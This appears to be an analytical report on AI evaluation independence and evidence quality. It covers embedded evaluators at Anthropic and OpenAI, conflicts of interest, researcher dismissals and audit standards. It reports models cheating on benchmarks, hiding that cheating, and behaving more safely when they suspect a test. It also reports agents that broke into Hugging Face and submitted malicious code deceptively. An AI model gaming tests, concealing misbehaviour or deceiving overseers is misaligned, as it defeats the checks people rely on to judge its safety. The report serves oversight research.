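In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), Joe Bak-Coleman argues that the leading evaluators are too closely tied to the AI industry for the public to trust them. He looked at the 12 members of the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, and found that the same people and donors kept recurring. For example, one METR board member used to advise Transluce, and the head of Guidelight once worked at OpenAI. He writes that billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move freely between all of them. He asks how people would feel about these ties if the companies were BP and Shell.

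People involved with the forum replied to Bak-Coleman by pointing him to AEF-1, the forum's published conditions for independent evaluations. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), he objects that the AEF-1 checklist covers only evaluation staff who work for the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation, so it misses people who have just left or are about to join. By comparison, the scientific journal PNAS treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. Bak-Coleman also imagines an evaluator who gives his shares in a company to his sister, who then offers him a job there at four times his salary. No specific question on the checklist would catch this.

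Bak-Coleman's real examples are less dramatic. One evaluator on METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with the company. He takes this from METR's own disclosures, but the checklist's question about simultaneous employment was still answered "no". Another METR researcher contributed to a report covering OpenAI soon after leaving the company. Evaluators can also have ties to a competitor of the company they assess. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, so Goodfire may now be assessing OpenAI while partly owned by a rival.

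It's hard to tell whether any of this changed a finding. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had sped up so much was awkward for a company whose chief executive had just called for a slower pace. But Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may have welcomed the finding. So the finding alone doesn't show whether the job talks led METR to soften it.

Hoping for a job at an AI company can also give evaluators a reason to be strict, because these companies want to hire people who are good at finding flaws, and a sharp report demonstrates that skill. Banning everyone with industry ties would also exclude a lot of expertise, because few people understand how companies train these models without having worked at one. Bak-Coleman describes a more practical rule, which two American heart associations use for the panels that write their medical guidelines. A panel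 member with a relevant tie can join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations it affects. METR could let someone who is in job talks with Anthropic explain the company's systems to the team but not help decide the conclusion.

Donors may influence evaluators too. METR refuses donations made by employees of the leading AI companies or at their direction. This policy doesn't exclude donors who own shares in those companies, and Bak-Coleman complains that AEF-1 allows donors to have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Relying on one donor is a separate risk. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a grant of $22.7 million from the foundation Coefficient Giving in October 2026 alone. Epoch, which runs AI benchmarks, would presumably find it hard to replace such a donor. METR has many donors, which should make it less beholden to any one of them.

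Donors may not want leniency. Bak-Coleman worries that their money ties evaluators to the industry, but he also says that much of it is meant, at least nominally, to prevent an AI catastrophe. Donors with that aim might find alarming results more interesting than reassuring ones.

### Reasons to sound the alarm

Evaluators have benefited from bad news about AI. CNBC wrote in October 2026 that they had been in a sleepy corner of the industry only two months earlier. Then the public learned what AI agents had been doing, and chief executives and the president turned to evaluators for help. In its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), METR thanks donors for their support and highlights a New York Times profile of the organisation. Evaluators' commitment to their mission might also bias them towards alarm. METR's account of its mission emphasises the possibility that humanity loses control of AI,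 and people who joined for that reason may read ambiguous evidence as worse than it is.

METR has nevertheless published results that were inconvenient for anyone hoping to show that AI was already accelerating AI research. Its *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a randomised trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI tools, even though they thought the tools were speeding them up. METR also announced its $71 million on 14 August, about two weeks before it published its findings on the Hugging Face break-in, so donors weren't rewarding it for those findings.

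It is easier to catch an evaluator exaggerating a model's danger than understating it. A developer wrongly accused of releasing a dangerous model has the data and the motive to rebut the charge, but hardly anyone outside the company can show that an evaluation was too lenient. Fear for their reputations therefore probably deters evaluators more from overstating danger than from understating it.

A reputation for strictness can still pay, because it makes a good review more valuable to the developer. In the earlier example of voluntary review, a 20% chance of losing $20 million from a bad verdict, plus $1 million in hosting costs, outweighed an approval worth $5 million. The developer breaks even when

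80% × value of approval = 20% × $20 million + $1 million

which makes the value of approval $6.25 million. If the reviewer's reputation for strictness makes its approval worth more than that, the developer will invite it after all. This works only if readers can tell which evaluators are strict, and they find out mainly by reading negative reviews. Control over publication therefore matters a great deal.

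### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October 2026. Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk-assessment teams. According to the company's announcement, quoted in Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic's staff can share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. The researchers do not have access to customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture.

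METR can publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require redactions, but only in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted text.

These terms are much better than those of a pilot at OpenAI that summer, when METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test the company's system for monitoring its agents. OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose those redactions. By contrast, in its pilot assessment of four companies earlier in the year, METR could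 state that the redacted material contained nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it noted.

Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets, and that Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. The fear is reasonable, since METR works with both companies and either would like to know what the other is doing. It justifies keeping some technical details secret, but not letting the companies veto reviewers' conclusions.

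METR is the only evaluator with this level of access. Anthropic plans a middle tier, whose members will see less but can publish without approval, and a bottom tier, whose members need approval to publish. SecureBio is in the bottom tier. Anthropic says anyone who evaluates the most advanced models needs expertise, independence, sufficient access and the freedom to publish without prior restriction. SecureBio doesn't yet have that freedom, so its arrangement doesn't meet Anthropic's own standard.

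Anthropic chose METR, but neither Reuters nor Infobae reports who picked the six researchers or who can end the arrangement. No law requires the arrangement, so Anthropic can presumably end it. The company compares the scheme to banking supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks, but those banks can't remove their examiners.

### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" in September. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, and their terms vary a good deal.

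| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | METR sets its own priorities within that run; narrower scope than METR had proposed |
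| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | Training runs, by analysing the internal workings of models | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; Goodfire will also publish what it learns |

In many cases, OpenAI can approve each member of an assessor's team and choose which employees the team speaks to, according to Mother Jones. If an employee who isn't on Apollo's approved list contacts Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that interviews matter because employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

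OpenAI may redact confidential information from Apollo's reports, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. This is a decent protection, but readers who can see only a conclusion have to trust Apollo about the evidence. The terms Mowshowitz quotes do not specify who can end an assessment early.

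He welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but notes that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. OpenAI and Transluce intend to carry out a longer assessment with broader access in early 2027, and a second METR assessment depends on METR and OpenAI agreeing on its scope. OpenAI may well know how strict each assessor has been by the time it settles the terms of this further work.

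### The dismissals at OpenAI

Embedded evaluators also need employees who are willing to talk to them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, three safety researchers who had played a large part in investigating the Hugging Face break-in.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he says OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says OpenAI told him that he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual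 property, which he denies. In a letter, all three fired researchers say Balesni took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

OpenAI gives a different account. In a statement that appears in full in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company says a thorough investigation found that the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the breach of trust went beyond what their letter described. OpenAI denies ever having fired anyone for raising concerns, and points out that many of its researchers work productively with outside safety organisations.

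The statement doesn't specify what the three did wrong, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. That may not matter much for evaluators, because employees who don't know exactly what got three colleagues fired will probably tell outsiders less, whatever the company intended. Balesni wrote that former colleagues had told him they were afraid to speak and worried that someone would search their phones.

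Under its terms, Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI against employees who are mistaken, and if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. But Apollo can hardly ask for confirmation without revealing what it has heard, and if OpenAI chose the interviewees, it may be able to guess who said it. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, which would give employees more protection.

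## Where an AI evaluation can be weakened without its showing

Even an evaluator with good access and colleagues who talk freely has to make dozens of small choices, few of which are visible in the final score. The options that take the least effort usually make a model look safer than it is, though some make it look more capable.

### Threats, thresholds and tasks

A useful evaluation starts from a specific threat. A test could help to answer whether a model would enable a biology student to make a known virus, but hardly whether it is "dangerous in biology". The developer also needs to fix its threshold in advance, because one that can move after the results are known will nearly always favour the developer. It is much easier to run some tests that look relevant, see how the model does, and then announce that the result falls short of danger.

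Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran AI Lab Watch, complained in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025) that developers rarely said what would change their minds. OpenAI, for example, argued that its models weren't dangerous hackers because they couldn't do well enough on professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, in which a hacker has to find a hidden string of text. Its Deep Research system had solved 70% of them, and the company didn't say what score would be too high. Anthropic had said of Claude Sonnet 3.7 that one biology benchmark had become too easy to be used to rule out danger. When it reported on Claude 4, it said its models were below the threshold, without mentioning its earlier view.

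One reader of the post defended very high thresholds by arguing that the tests don't require the long-term memory that real projects do. The argument is reasonable, but outsiders can weigh it only if the developer makes it. A reviewer should ask for a dated statement of the threshold and of the attacker the developer has in mind. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a 2025 assessment of developers' safety policies, gave one developer 75% for matching its elicitation to the resources of likely attackers, and called for detail on what resources the developer assumed they had.

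The choice of tasks can make a score too low or too high. ExploitGym is the cyber benchmark that OpenAI's agents were supposed to be working on when they broke into Hugging Face. Its creators estimate that 30–40% of its targets are impossible to exploit in the required way, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). If 35% of the tasks are impossible, a model that scores 60% has solved more than 90% of the rest. Public benchmarks can make scores too high, because a model with internet access may find the answers. CAISI reports that models' performance fell by about 15% when Scale AI blocked access to Hugging Face, which hosts many benchmarks. To catch either problem, a reviewer needs a working solution for each task and a list of what the model could reach online.

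### Elicitation and repeated attempts

Outsiders can see very little of how a developer elicits its models' abilities. Stein-Perlman admits that he cherry-picked his examples because public information didn't allow anything more systematic. In the most striking one, other researchers repeated some of Meta's cyber tests with better elicitation, and the score on one set of tasks rose from 5% to 100%. Meta's conclusion that the model lacked dangerous cyber abilities turned out to be right, but its tests gave no good reason to believe it.

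In another of Stein-Perlman's examples, Anthropic got a score of 0.21 from Claude Sonnet 3.6 on a set of AI research tasks, although METR had already got 0.51 from the same model on the same tasks. Anthropic warned that the two scores weren't directly comparable. Stein-Perlman accepts that there may be a good reason for this but thinks the company should have explained it.

Reading transcripts, the full records of what a model did in a test, can reveal some cases of poor elicitation. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* highlights refusals and tool-use errors, which can make a capable model score zero.

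A stronger check is a positive control, which runs the same procedure on a model known to have the ability. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) explains why a negative result means little without one. Suppose a reviewer initially sees a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and the procedure raises a false alarm for 5% of models that lack it. If the procedure detects the ability in 90% of the models that have it, a negative result lowers the chance to about 3%. If it detects the ability in only 40%, the chance is still about 14%. The evaluator would report finding no dangerous ability in both cases.

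OpenAI said in August 2026 that it tests capabilities at its models' maximum reasoning effort, to get an upper bound. This is good practice, but the result isn't strictly an upper bound, since better tools or more attempts might raise the score. The company runs its safety evaluations at the lowest reasoning settings it offers, because these cover the vast majority of use. The safety results are therefore a fair guide to ordinary conversations, but may be a poor guide to how a model behaves when it works on a hard problem for hours. A reviewer would want safety results at both settings.

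The number of attempts allowed also greatly affects the score. Google DeepMind at first reported a score of about 0.15 on its test of AI research ability, then recalculated it to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. Anthropic once planned to give its models ten attempts at each task, reasoning that someone could probably improve a model that succeeds 10% of the time. Such a model has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Stein-Perlman found that Anthropic and OpenAI were allowing only one attempt.

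An evaluation with too few runs can miss rare misbehaviour. If a model does something harmful once in every 50 responses to a prompt, five runs will miss it about 90% of the time and 150 runs about 5% of the time. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) points out that a model's average failure rate can look stable while failures on many individual prompts go undetected. Running every prompt 150 times would be very expensive, so the paper presents a method that tries to predict which prompts are most likely to have hidden failures and runs those more times. A reviewer should at least ask how many runs there were and whether the score is an average or the best of several.

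### Comparing models with people

A score of 60% on a biology test is hard to interpret without knowing how people score on it. A careful evaluator pays suitable experts, gives them enough time and the same tools as the model, and reports how many took part. A cheaper comparison might use a few students, or experts with no incentive to try hard. Weak human scores make the model look more impressive, so they tend to produce false alarms. Comparing the model only with world-class specialists may make it look harmless when it could still help a novice a lot.

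An even easier way to weaken an evaluation is to leave out any comparison with human performance. Stein-Perlman noted that Google DeepMind published six multiple-choice results to support its view that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked dangerous abilities in areas such as biological weapons, but didn't compare them with human performance. OpenAI did compare its model o3 with human experts in biology. o3 matched or substantially outperformed them on three tests, and did so well on a fourth that the test was nearly too easy to be useful. OpenAI still concluded that o3 fell below its threshold for high risk, and didn't explain why.

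METR's time horizons depend on human comparisons too, because METR measures a task's length by how long people take to do it. If those people were slower than typical professionals, every model's horizon would be too long. A reviewer should find out who they were and how well they already knew the work.

### Three time horizons for one model

In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its usual software tasks and tried to estimate the model's time horizon at a 50% success rate. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same kind of harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In others it put code that would reveal the hidden tests into its intermediate submissions. METR's estimate changed more than twentyfold depending on how it chose to score these attempts.

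| How METR scored cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out altogether | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | none given |

How an evaluator scores cheating can change a model's measured time horizon. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at 20-hour tasks, solving three honestly, failing three honestly and cheating on the other four. If cheating counts as failure, the model succeeds 30% of the time and its horizon is below 20 hours. If cheating counts as success, the model succeeds 70% of the time and its horizon is above 20 hours. If the evaluator excludes the attempts with cheating, the model has three successes in six attempts and a horizon of exactly 20 hours, but based on much less data.

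None of these methods is obviously right. Scoring cheating as failure treats the model as unable to do the task honestly, which may be wrong if it takes any shortcut it sees. Scoring it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding it from Sol's results left METR with no data for several informative long tasks.

METR published all three estimates and said that none was a robust measurement. It could easily have published only the 11.3-hour estimate, which came from its standard method. Readers would then have put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* does based on that figure. They wouldn't have known that Sol cheated so often, or how much the estimate depended on how METR chose to treat the cheating.

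The 270-hour estimate, nearly seven working weeks, would have looked like an enormous leap if reported alone, although METR considers its tasks unreliable at that length. The 71-hour estimate might have seemed a sensible compromise, even though its confidence interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. With an interval that wide, readers can learn almost nothing from the estimate about how much longer than 13 hours the horizon might be.

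METR based its overall judgement on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared. It concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art and couldn't fully automate AI research. This conclusion seems plausible, but it rests partly on the developer's own figures. OpenAI also had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR says the company was checking only for confidential material and that no conclusions changed as a result. METR still told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

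A reviewer who receives a single time horizon should therefore ask for the estimate under each method and for the number of attempts that involved cheating. METR believes that the prompts and the exact task wording can affect how often a model cheats, so the reviewer should see those too.

### Looking for cheating

METR could give three estimates only because it had looked for cheating. An evaluator who doesn't look will count every successful cheat as a success and unknowingly report the highest of the three.

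Sol isn't unusual in trying to cheat, since every model that UK AISI tested for this did so, according to its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026). Asking the model is the easiest check, but models didn't reliably admit to cheating, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either. UK AISI manually reviews transcripts for all the capability evaluations it publishes, and says that to the best of its knowledge it has missed no cheating. It worries that pressure to keep up with faster releases will make this review difficult.

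CAISI had too many transcripts for people to read, so it used AI models to review them. Its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends starting with overzealous reviewers and having people check what they flag. The AI reviewers did better when they were given the intended solution, and when CAISI compared several reviewers' judgments. CAISI found successful cheating in at least 0.3% of the records for one set of hacking challenges, and two kinds of successful cheating in at least 0.1% and 0.2% of the records for a coding benchmark. Rates this low would barely change a score, so Sol's case is much more serious than the usual one.

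Sometimes the evaluator's rules are at fault. CAISI's instructions for one benchmark forbade models to look up more information about a software flaw, even though a human researcher would normally download the program's source code and inspect it. Enforcing that rule would have made models look less capable than they were. CAISI also learned from transcripts posted by other evaluators that it had been running a coding benchmark with internet access while they ran it without. Reviewers should ask for a sample of transcripts and the exact test settings, since two scores on the same benchmark may not measure the same thing.

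### When a model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness is harder to deal with than cheating. Apollo found that GPT-5.5 often seemed to recognise tests of its alignment, but this doesn't establish that recognising them changed its behaviour. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo that gives better evidence. A model acted covertly more often when the researchers suppressed its reasoning about its situation, and less often when they introduced reasoning about being in an evaluation. Awareness of a test can therefore make a model look safer than it is.

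The effect of a model suspecting that it is being tested varies. *SayDo* (2026), which tested models as robot controllers, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of those in which it didn't, but that awareness had no systematic effect on outcomes. In one episode, a model suspected that it was in a simulated test and that the right answer might be to refuse. It then decided that pouring the liquid was probably the expected response, and poured it.

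The robot's reasoning fits *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026), which argues that the kind of test a model thinks it faces matters more than whether it suspects one. A model that believes someone is measuring its abilities may be more willing to comply with a harmful request. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) finds only a weak connection between recognising a test and behaving differently, though it studied the behaviour in depth in only one model.

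The low-effort way to handle evaluation awareness is to report the percentage of samples in which the model mentions being tested. According to Forkast, Apollo found that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Sol may have recognised fewer tests, or it may have learned not to mention its suspicions, a possibility that OpenAI raised in its own report on the model. A reviewer can't tell which from the percentage, and should ask for an experiment that changes the model's level of suspicion and measures the effect on its behaviour.

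Evaluators can also make tests look more like ordinary use. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI took real conversations, removed users' identities, and had the new model write the last reply. It acknowledged that this can't fully reproduce the conditions in which people use the model. In a similar test on coding tasks from OpenAI's employees, Sol did something a reasonable user would strongly object to in about one of every 400 tasks. To its credit, OpenAI published this figure even though it was worse than GPT-5.5's.

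Evaluation awareness also weakens positive controls. A procedure may work well on a reference model that doesn't notice the test but badly on a newer model that does. Success on the reference model then makes a negative result on the newer one look like stronger evidence than it is.

### From the result to the conclusion

Reviewers should ask what the developer is claiming, what it tested, and what evidence connects the two, as Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* recommends. Stein-Perlman's main complaint was that this connection was missing, and Alek Westover and Adam Kaufman criticised Google for the same reason on Redwood Research's blog. A developer that doesn't connect its tests to its claims avoids a lot of difficult thinking and can draw almost any conclusion from its scores. Sometimes the evidence is of the wrong kind, and METR objected for this reason to Anthropic's use of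 a staff survey.

METR observed that Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour, but took some reassurance from the fact that OpenAI had detected and reported these problems. If later models misbehave much less, METR might become more worried, since those models may have learned to avoid detection. METR tied its reassurance to particular practices that an outsider with enough access could check, so evidence could count against its argument even though it looks irrefutable. These practices include OpenAI monitoring its internal use of models and avoiding training them to have innocent-looking reasoning.

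Some of Stein-Perlman's criticisms are now out of date. In 2025, developers mostly argued that their models weren't capable enough to be dangerous. He later wrote in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* that companies had begun to argue that their safeguards kept the models safe instead. OpenAI did this when it released GPT-6.2 Astra. A weak capability test does less damage when the developer already assumes that the model is dangerous, but reviewers then have to examine the safeguard tests as closely as they would capability tests. The complaint about unexplained scores still applies, judging by Mowshowitz's reading of the Gemini 4 report.

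### What readers can check

A developer can do all of this well without readers being able to tell. *From Claim to Check*, Archie Chaudhury's paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), examined 61 claims in 16 public documents from 12 companies and other model creators. Using only the information released with each claim, he could directly verify 21%, or about 13. The usual obstacles were vague wording, incomplete descriptions of the test, and no access to the materials needed to check the claim.

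This study was small and used its own scoring scheme, and a claim that nobody can verify may still be true. But a larger study at the same conference had a similar result. In *From Claims to Compliance*, Chandra Mahule rated 412 claims and found 38% of them well supported, but only 26% of those about safety. Most of the documents were model cards from Hugging Face, which hosts models from many kinds of developers, so the result may not hold for the largest companies.

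Omitting details from a write-up makes every earlier shortcut harder to detect, though it has no consistent effect on the score. Much of this is easy to fix, because developers already know how many attempts they allowed and which tools the model had. Reporting standards such as STREAM call for disclosing this kind of information. If details need to stay secret, the developer could show them to a reviewer in confidence.

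### Six days and 1,300 transcripts

Some weaknesses come from having too much evidence and too little time. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face break-in, their three researchers had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They also had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents posted on their own message board.

OpenAI set the dates the investigation could cover and agreed with the investigators on seven questions. These didn't include whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern, how it had arisen in training, or whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective. The investigators couldn't run the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had deactivated. They spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and found them forthcoming.

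The evidence improved because the investigators kept complaining about its gaps. For the first four days they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, a method that could easily miss agents that used the message board without attacking anyone. For the last two days OpenAI provided a much fuller set. The investigators then tried to trace 100 randomly chosen messages to transcripts, and concluded that they had transcripts from the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Any reviewer of a large investigation could ask for a check like this.

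The investigators had no such solution for reading the transcripts. Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis, using about $400,000 of free computing credits, and wrote over a thousand pages. One copy missed a large amount of data while preparing a draft chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Mother Jones reports that Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher, wrote that the output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

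Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying. In one case an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent description, and Sol's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. These errors could have made the attackers look more honest, or more impressive and better coordinated, than they were. About 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of Sol. METR noticed no lies in Sol's analysis but wasn't confident it would have caught them.

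METR argues that it could not have done the investigation in the time it had without AI, which is surely right. But a less candid team could have reported that it "reviewed 1,300 transcripts", and readers would have assumed that people had read them. A reviewer should ask how many transcripts a person read, and how often the AI was wrong on those.

### Bad evidence without bad intent

None of the cases here proves that anyone weakened a test on purpose. CAISI, which had no model to sell, found that it had accidentally left the solution to one of its hacking challenges in a file that the models could read. Asterisk's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?*, an older article about how AI companies skew their reports, cautions that exaggerated claims needn't be deliberate, because it is hard to know how well a model performs.

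Honest but hurried testers would also make errors that all favour the developer, because poor elicitation lowers capability scores whoever does it. Better evidence of a motive would be an internal message showing that the testers knew of a stronger method and avoided it, or records showing that the developer ran several versions and published the most convenient one. Outsiders almost never see such records. Anthropic's move from ten attempts to one, for instance, might have been meant to lower scores or to save money, or Anthropic might have had good reasons for it.

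METR has been more open than most about its motives. It wrote that, during the Hugging Face investigation, it knew its report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. It admitted that this affected its judgement while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, but stood by its substantive conclusions. Readers can't tell exactly how this changed the report, but they have reason to be more cautious about its tone and emphasis than about its count of the agents.

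## What review standards require as evidence

A reviewer who finds a weakness in a test needs a basis for rejecting the evidence. Published standards could provide one by stating in advance how good a test has to be, but most concentrate on who does the reviewing, what the reviewer may see and what the public learns afterwards.

A rule about the strength of evidence might, for example, let a developer claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability only if the procedure used to test it has detected that ability in a model known to have it. A developer could hire an independent evaluator, give it full access and publish all its findings, and still not meet this rule.

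### The main standards compared

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) is an open letter from more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit, the lower two of which are the most practical at present. The Frontier Model Forum's 2025 report describes how its member companies use outside assessors. METR has proposed a way to assess the risk that humans lose control of AI. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a set of commitments that companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act.

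| Standard | Evidence to show | What counts as too little | Who checks | What follows a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators' letter (voluntary) | Methods, findings and terms of access | No threshold | Several independent organisations | Evaluators can tell the board and publish |
| Audit level 1 (proposal) | Outside tests, plus company documents and statements | Glaring problems | One evaluator or a small team | The company can fix faults before publication |
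| Audit level 2 (proposal) | Repeated company tests, logs, interviews and decision records | Cherry-picked results, or practice that departs from policy | Accredited evaluators | The company can fix faults before publication |
| Frontier Model Forum report (description of practice) | Test results, methods and reasoning | Conclusions that go beyond the data | Assessors whom the developer engages | Findings inform the developer's decision |
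| METR's proposal (voluntary) | Incidents, agents' ability to escape detection, and the speed of AI progress | A clean record that training may have produced | METR, working with the developer | Publication, including any limits on access |
| EU Code (voluntary to sign) | Rigorous, reproducible tests | Elicitation weaker than a realistic misuser's | The developer and outside evaluators | The European Commission can enforce the AI Act |

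The third column is the vaguest. Several entries describe bad evidence, but none includes a figure, such as the share of dangerous models that a test must catch.

### The evaluators' letter

Most of the letter's conditions would make it safer for an evaluator to be strict. Its signatories want developers to embed several evaluation organisations and let them report where they disagree with each other or with company staff. A developer shouldn't own or govern an evaluator, have other significant business with it, or make any payment depend on its findings. Evaluators should get the same access as senior staff who do similar risk assessments, and should be able to speak to employees one to one. The signatories also want evaluators to have protection against retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that continues after unfavourable findings.

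But an evaluator could meet all these conditions and still run a prompt only five times when finding a rare failure would take 150 runs. The letter calls for "scientific objectivity" and openness about methods, which would help readers spot the problem, but they would have to decide for themselves whether five runs were enough.

The signatories cite AEF-1, the forum's conditions for independent evaluations, as an example of terms others could adopt, and name Transluce, METR and SecureBio as early users. Joe Bak-Coleman objected that AEF-1's checklist misses some conflicts of interest. Fixing that would make evaluators more independent, but it wouldn't establish how much evidence they should demand.

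Independence is easier to write rules about than test quality because outsiders can often check it. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture, the first embedded evaluator that Anthropic named, already runs a joint business group with the company. Anthropic will also pay Accenture directly for its evaluation work. The letter's condition about other significant business seems to rule Accenture out, and anyone who had read about the partnership could see this. Judging whether Accenture's tests are good enough would require expertise and probably the transcripts.

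The letter also has a potentially large gap on disclosure, because it lets developers redact information for a limited time to protect a few interests, including intellectual property. A person familiar with past negotiations told Reuters that information the companies consider crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. A developer could therefore follow the letter and still withhold the evidence readers most need, at least for a while.

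*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from the AI governance research group GovAI, came out three days after the letter and goes into more detail. It recommends continuous assessments, with detailed reports at least every quarter and clear routes for escalating concerns. The assessments would cover how a developer monitors its internal AI agents, the agents' security controls and permissions, and whether the developer's models are aligned. The paper discusses seven design questions, on scope, information gathering, duration, timing, terms of engagement, disclosure and escalation. None of the seven is about how strong the evidence must be, though frequent reports would at least limit how long a weak finding stayed in use.

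### What each level of audit can find

The audit levels come closer to a standard of evidence, because Brundage and colleagues specify what an auditor at each level could and couldn't detect.

A level 1 audit typically takes a few weeks. The auditors test several versions of a model from outside, can switch off some of its safeguards, and see a limited amount of internal information. They accept most of what the company tells them without checking it. They should find dangerous abilities that standard methods bring out, but will miss those that require more sophisticated methods.

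One example of a level 1 conclusion is that a three-week evaluation found no evidence that a system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. A careful auditor could truthfully write that, but a reader might easily take it to mean the system couldn't help. A negative result means little if the procedure often misses the ability, and the levels don't include detection rates, so readers can't tell how much the result should reassure them.

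A level 2 audit takes months. The auditors repeat a sample of the company's own evaluations, inspect some of its logs and decision records, interview staff in several departments, and check that the model they test is the one in use. These checks should expose careless work and cherry-picked results, but the auditors have to assume that their sample is representative.

Auditors who repeat only a sample of a developer's evaluations can miss many of the careless ones. If a developer ran 20 evaluations, three of them carelessly, and auditors repeated five at random, they would have a 60% chance of picking at least one of the careless ones. If only one was careless, the chance would be 25%. A developer who could influence which five the auditors chose might reduce either chance to zero.

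Repeating an evaluation also shows only that the developer did what it reported. If the original test gave the model broken tools, an exact repeat will produce the same misleadingly low score. Brundage and colleagues partly deal with this by having level 2 auditors attack the model's safeguards themselves and look for sandbagging. They also want auditors to be free to set their own criteria instead of just validating the company's.

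The two higher levels would make deception much harder. At level 3, auditors could examine any system or decision over several years, and someone other than the company would have to pay them. According to Brundage and colleagues, even this wouldn't satisfy a very sceptical observer when the stakes were very high, because the company might still deceive its auditors. Level 4 adds unannounced inspections, several separately chosen audit teams, and rewards for whistleblowers who reveal hidden computing.

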